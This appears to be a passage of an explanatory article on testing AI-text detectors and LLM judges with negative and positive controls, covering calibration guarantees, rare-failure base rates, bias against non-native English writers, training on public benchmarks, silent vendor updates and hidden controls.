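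To set the threshold, the tester first chooses the highest acceptable error rate among accepted verdicts, say 10%. For each possible threshold, the tester counts how many calibration verdicts would be accepted and how many of those would be wrong, then calculates a 95% upper bound on the error rate. The tester uses the loosest threshold whose bound is at most 10%. If no accepted verdicts are wrong, 29 are enough to meet this limit. If five are wrong, it takes 103, which is an observed error rate of only 4.9%.

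The guarantee has two parts. With a confidence of 95%, the calibration set will lead to a threshold at which no more than 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong. In symbols, if R is the true error rate among accepted verdicts, α the limit and δ the permitted chance of failure:

Pr(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The bound on the error rate holds only if the calibration cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same source. Badshah and colleagues say that a new calibration is needed if the task, the judge or the model writing the answers changes. The proof also covers only thresholds fixed in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes the bound somewhat optimistic, so they offer a stricter version that accounts for the search. Even with the ordinary version, the average error rate stayed at or below the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set.

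Strict limits make a judge abstain often. When Qwen3-8B judged answers from another copy of the same model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it gave almost no verdicts at a limit of 5%. It gave verdicts on 4% of answers at a limit of 10%, 49% at 15% and 74% at 20%. These figures include a second attempt in which an uncertain judge could read web search results. On another question set, at a limit of 20%, the search raised the share of answers with a verdict from 7% to 82%.

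A judge can meet the guarantee without being useful. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper by the same researchers on a related method for comparing two answers, notes that a judge that always abstains meets it trivially. A judge that never abstains and calls every answer correct also meets it if 95% of the answers are correct and the limit is 10%, even though its J is zero and it lets every wrong answer through. To protect honest students, a school would have to set the limit on accusations alone, by counting only the cases the tool labels "AI".

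The uncertainty score also has to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Ravikumar tried a related method on the recommenders, discarding the items for which the models stated the least confidence. Across 48 tests, the share of invented items never fell by more than 1.65 percentage points, and it rose in 18 of them. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100, while the share of recommended items that existed ranged from 39% to 99%.

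### One failure in a thousand

Both uses of a calibration set become difficult when what a judge checks for is very rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 LLM judges at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. Each judge checks the tools' output for one kind of failure, such as a factual error, excessive praise or the mishandling of a student in crisis. Analysts review the flags to decide whether a product needs changing.

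As the products improved, real failures became rare and false alarms took over. Rohlfs and colleagues write that a false-positive rate as low as 1% swamps the real failures. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a fault, and a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% checks 100,000 responses:

- 100 responses are faulty, and the judge flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 responses are fine, and the judge flags 999 of them.
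- Of the 1,094 flags, 95 are right, which is 8.7%.

The raw flag rate, 1.1%, is eleven times the true failure rate. Sensitivity has little effect on the flag rate, because a judge that missed half of the faults would still raise 1,049 flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the same result for rare rule-breaking online content, and suggests applying the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In this example, the false-positive rate is more than nine-tenths of the measured rate.

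But the correction needs a very precise estimate of the false-positive rate. If the judge flagged ten of 1,000 known negatives, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate would run from 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to more than 0.6%, even though the true rate is 0.1%. Narrowing that range to between 0.05% and 0.15% would take well over 150,000 known negatives. Even then, the analysts would not know which 95 of the 1,094 flags were correct.

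MagicSchool's own records look much like the example. Over six months, its judges raised about 140,000 flags in 2.5 million checks, and a second model disagreed with 94% of them. The second model can be wrong too, so 94% is not a measured false-positive rate. Error rates could also change overnight, which would make any earlier calibration useless. After a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to investigate before they could conclude that the products had not changed.

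The company therefore changed the judges instead of correcting their totals. It chose the best model for each judge and rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear or pervasive faults counted. Most judges now run up to five times on the same response and raise a flag only if every run finds a fault. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the 21 judges originally raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct. After the changes, they raised 88, of which 43 were correct. The false-positive rate fell from about 7.6% to 0.09%. In the example above, a rate of 0.09% would produce about 90 false flags alongside the 95 correct ones.

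The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases. Fixed rules also dismissed many of the original flags without a person reading each one, so the 24 may be an undercount.

The team wrote 570 severe failures as known positives, between 12 and 79 for each judge, and after the changes every judge caught all the failures written for it. For a judge with only 12, the true detection rate could be as low as 73.5%. The failures were also deliberately blatant, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judges catch moderate ones. When runs disagree on a response, it goes into a separate, lower-priority record. Rohlfs and colleagues accept that tradeoff because these judges work after the fact, but say it would be wrong for a system that moderates content as students see it.

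## What passing a control does not show

Passing negative controls justifies trust in a detector's positive verdicts only if four other things are true. The detector must be able to recognise real positives, the controls must resemble the cases it is used on, the detector must not have learned the controls in training, and the version that passed must be the one people are using.

### A tool that rarely says yes

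Isley and colleagues, who ran detectors on applications to a master's programme, also tested five of its admissions staff. Each read up to 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written, and rated how likely AI authorship was on a six-point scale. One officer gave nearly every essay a 2, "moderately likely human". This officer would have had an almost perfect record on known negatives alone, but the ratings were useless for finding AI writing.

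Low sensitivity also makes a detector's flags less trustworthy. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 essays were written by AI. At a false-positive rate of 0.6%, roughly the highest consistent with Pangram's clean record in the Epoch AI test, 95 flags were correct and about five were wrong. A detector with the same clean record that catches only 5% of the AI essays would raise five correct flags and about five wrong ones, and the negative controls can't distinguish it from the first detector.

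Two detectors can both do well on the controls and still give different results on real cases. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged an average of 0.8% of applicants and Pangram 0.3%. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 56% and Pangram 46%. GPTZero may have caught AI writing that Pangram missed, made more errors on recent essays, or used a different cutoff between "AI" and "mixed". Results on the pre-ChatGPT essays can't show which explanation is right. Isley and colleagues say they cannot estimate how much AI writing the detectors missed, because they don't know which applicants used AI.

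Pangram flagged newspaper articles as AI more readily than GPTZero did. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) compared the two detectors on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero labelled 108 of Pangram's AI articles human, but only 10 of its human articles AI or mixed.

Sensitivity also varies with the kind of text. Pangram 4 made almost no errors on the old web pages that Visokay and colleagues gave it, but it caught 70.8% of AI-written texts in languages other than English, and the older open model caught 36.3%. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on more than 200,000 samples and found that they often missed AI text written in the styles of underrepresented groups. The known positives therefore have to resemble the real cases as closely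 as the negatives do.

### Essays by non-native English writers

A detector can do well on its controls and badly on other kinds of human writing. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven popular detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false-positive rate was about 5%, which a school might have considered a pass. On 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, the average was 61%. Eighteen of these essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one.

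The likely explanation was perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the average rate at which the detectors flagged them fell to 12%. This is strong evidence against the detectors, since an AI had edited the essays. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%, but this is weaker evidence because "human" is no longer clearly the right answer for an essay that ChatGPT has rewritten.

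The two groups of writers also differed in age and in the task they were set, so language may not account for the whole gap. Later studies have tested newer detectors, some on the same essays and some on other writing:

| Detector | Texts | Flagged, non-native writers | Flagged, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven, 2023 | TOEFL and US school essays | 61% of 91 | 5% of 88 |
| Plagramme | The same essays | 23% | 0% |
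| GPTZero | Journal abstracts | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| ZeroGPT | Journal abstracts | 5 of 36 | 7 of 36 |
| DetectGPT | Journal abstracts | 13 of 36 | 10 of 36 |

The Plagramme results come from *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026). Plagramme is a commercial detector that scores individual sentences. The paper averaged those scores to get a verdict on each essay, so a teacher using the product might see something different. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity, a measure of how predictable text is, so perplexity doesn't explain the remaining gap. The detector wrongly flagged 2% of Czech essays by non-native writers and 1% of those by native schoolchildren, a difference that could easily be chance.

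The abstracts come from *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, which used articles published before ChatGPT. ZeroGPT and DetectGPT performed poorly for every group, and the differences between the groups amount to two or three abstracts. GPTZero made no errors in 36 trials, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true error rate of 8%.

The admissions essays are better evidence. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero or Pangram had a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But the essays came from applicants to a competitive programme, who had time to revise. A detector that shows no bias on such essays might still wrongly flag weaker writers more often in a timed exam.

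Open detectors vary far more. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on more than 100,000 documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. All 13 detectors used the same threshold of 0.5 on rescaled scores, so the extremes are weak evidence of how well the detectors could perform. A detector that flags everything at that threshold might work at another. The study also included no known AI text, so Binoculars, the detector with a rate of 0%, might have missed all AI text at that threshold too.

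The 2023 finding no longer holds for every detector. GPTZero and Pangram seem to have largely closed the gap, at least on polished writing, but Plagramme had not on the TOEFL essays. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that carefully developed detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. That seems right, but a school can't learn from it whether the detector it bought is one of them.

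Non-native writers face a further risk when they polish their English with AI. In the study of abstracts, GPTZero labelled 25% of polished abstracts by non-native authors as entirely AI, compared with 11% of those by native authors. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, found no such difference in letters to a dermatology journal, where detectors flagged 75% to 85% of polished letters whatever the authors' language background. Both studies inferred language background from where the authors worked. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, criticise this method because many researchers at American institutions grew up speaking another language. Polished texts are not known negatives, but if non-native writers polish their work more often, even a detector that treats all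 polished text alike will flag them more often.

Controls can also differ from the real cases in ways unrelated to the writer. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple detector on Czech books and journalism. It wrongly flagged 1% of human texts from the same sources but 80% of university thesis abstracts. Another of their detectors seemed biased against non-native writers, wrongly flagging 48% of their essays and 28% of those by native schoolchildren. But the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible formatting character. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 58% of the schoolchildren's essays, reversing the apparent bias.

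### Controls the detector has already seen

If a detector's maker trained it on a text labelled "human", a correct verdict on that text may show only that the detector memorized it. A text's fame can therefore help a trained detector classify it correctly, although it led the perplexity-based detector to flag the Constitution. Public benchmarks carry the same risk. The 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources*, on which Pangram and GPTZero made no errors, came from RAID, a public collection that any maker could have used for training.

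In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Pangram's founders, Emi and Spero (2024), write that competing commercial detectors have probably trained on common public datasets. For this reason, the founders copied part of their own benchmark by hand from individual websites. They then published the benchmark, so a detector released since then could have trained on it too.

Makers also retrain detectors on the human writing that they got wrong. Emi and Spero describe their version of this, called hard-negative mining:

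1. Collect about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, and set aside 4 million for testing.
2. Train a first detector on 40,000 examples of each type of writing. Each human document is paired with a "synthetic mirror", an AI text on the same topic and of similar length.
3. Run the detector on the rest of the human documents and collect up to 10,000 false positives of each type.
4. Generate a mirror for each false positive, add both texts to the training set and train again.
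5. Repeat until the detector stops improving.

Most documents are too easy to teach the detector anything, so mining finds the few that still cause mistakes. Adding more random examples stopped helping at about 40,000 per type, and accuracy never exceeded 98%. Without the mirrors, a detector that had wrongly flagged a batch of hotel reviews could learn that all hotel reviews are human.

Mining cut the overall false-positive rate on the test documents from 2.29% to 0.02%. The detector can't have memorised those documents, so it did improve on writing of the same kinds. The result is weaker evidence of improvement on new kinds, because the test documents came from the same sources as the training ones. Emi and Spero also note that many human reviews closely resemble each other, so a review that wasn't in the training set may still be very similar to one that was.

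They therefore kept all email out of training. The first detector wrongly flagged 6.6% of emails. The report gives the mined detector's rate as 0.8% in the text and 0.00% in a table. The zero may come from a later version that they trained on email, which made no errors on 1,000 held-out emails. Even 0.8% is a large improvement for a type of writing the mined detector was not trained on, and this detector missed only about 2% of AI-written emails.

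A maker can also fix a detector's error on one well-known text without fixing the underlying problem. Suppose a detector flags the Constitution as AI-written, its maker adds the document to the human training texts, and the next version passes. A tester could find out what changed by running the new version on obscure eighteenth-century charters and on chatbot imitations of them. If it clears the charters and flags the imitations, it has improved. If it still flags the charters, the fix covers only the Constitution. If it clears both, it has learned to treat old legal prose as human, and a cheat can get past it by having a chatbot write in that style.

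The same doubt applies to the TOEFL essays, which Liang and colleagues put online. GPTZero announced in October 2023 that it had fixed the problem, and Emi and Spero report that its updated model flagged 7.7% of the essays, or 1.1% if "possible AI content" doesn't count as a flag. A better detector would produce that result, but so would one that had trained on the essays. Pangram flagged none of them, and its makers say they had kept all 91 out of training. They also report no false positives on 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and a rate of 0.09% on 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates, but they don't say whether they kept those essays out of training. The admissions essays are more convincing here because they came from a university's private files.

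### The version that passed

Most people use detectors and chatbots over the internet, so the maker can replace the model, move the threshold or rewrite the hidden instructions without the user noticing. Such a silent update can change a tool's verdicts overnight, as a vendor's upgrade did with MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge.

Even announced updates make evidence hard to combine. Three studies that could be cited together as evidence that Pangram works each tested a different model. Russell and colleagues used Pangram 2 for their newspaper results, and warn that the examples they display may reflect newer versions. Isley and colleagues used Pangram 3.1, and Visokay and colleagues used Pangram 4.

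A detector's false-positive rate depends on which labels count as an accusation as well as on the model. Pangram's rate of 0.3% for applicants counts only essays labelled "AI". If "mixed" counts too, the rate is between 6% and 12%, depending on the year. How the text is prepared can also change the verdict. When Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and stray formatting from the applicants' files, 1,015 essays got a different label, and 865 of those changed from AI to not AI. The detector passed the control on the cleaned text, so a university that pastes in the whole file can't assume the same false-positive rate.

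An auditor should therefore record:

- the product, its version number and the date of each run
- whether the text went through the public website or a programming interface, which may run different versions
- the threshold, and which labels count as a "yes"
- the exact text submitted, including any cleaning or cutting
- the full output, with scores as well as labels
- for a prompted classifier, the complete prompt and the model's settings

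Some companies let developers request a dated version of a model. Al Ali and colleagues, for example, generated their AI texts with the 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Where that isn't possible, the auditor can keep a small set of texts of both kinds and rerun it every week. If a detector normally gives identical scores to identical text, any change in the scores reveals an update, even if every verdict stays the same. A chatbot's answers vary from run to run, so the auditor would have to run each text several times and look for a change in the proportion of each answer. The auditor shouldn't also use these texts to estimate error rates, because the maker receives them every week and may eventually train on them.

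### Controls hidden among real cases

The best protection is to use fresh, unpublished controls from the same population as the real cases, and mix them in so that nobody handling the cases knows which they are. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays a term. It could add 100 that students wrote under supervision on the same questions, and 50 that chatbots wrote, some using students' notes or imitating a student's style. One administrator removes names and dates, shuffles the files and keeps the key. The essays then go through the usual process, in which staff decide which flags to pursue. The administrator checks the key after those decisions but before anyone contacts a student.

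This control tests the version in use, on the day it is used, with the university's way of preparing files. It also measures staff errors. If staff knew that a batch contained only human essays, they would dismiss every flag in it, and the test would not show how they treat flags on real students' essays.

The admissions study comes closest to this. Its old essays were unpublished, came from the same programme as the new ones and mostly answered the same questions. But the researchers analysed them as a separate group of known age, and no staff had to decide whether to accuse anyone. The study also had no known positives. The pre-ChatGPT essays will also become less representative as people pick up habits from the AI text they read. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, expect this to narrow the gap between human and AI writing. The university in the example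 therefore needs newly written essays, despite the drawbacks of supervised writing.

Hidden controls also take a long time to give a precise estimate. If none of the 100 human essays leads to an accusation, the true rate of false accusations could still be 3%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take three terms, and if the maker updates the detector during that time, the university has to start counting again.
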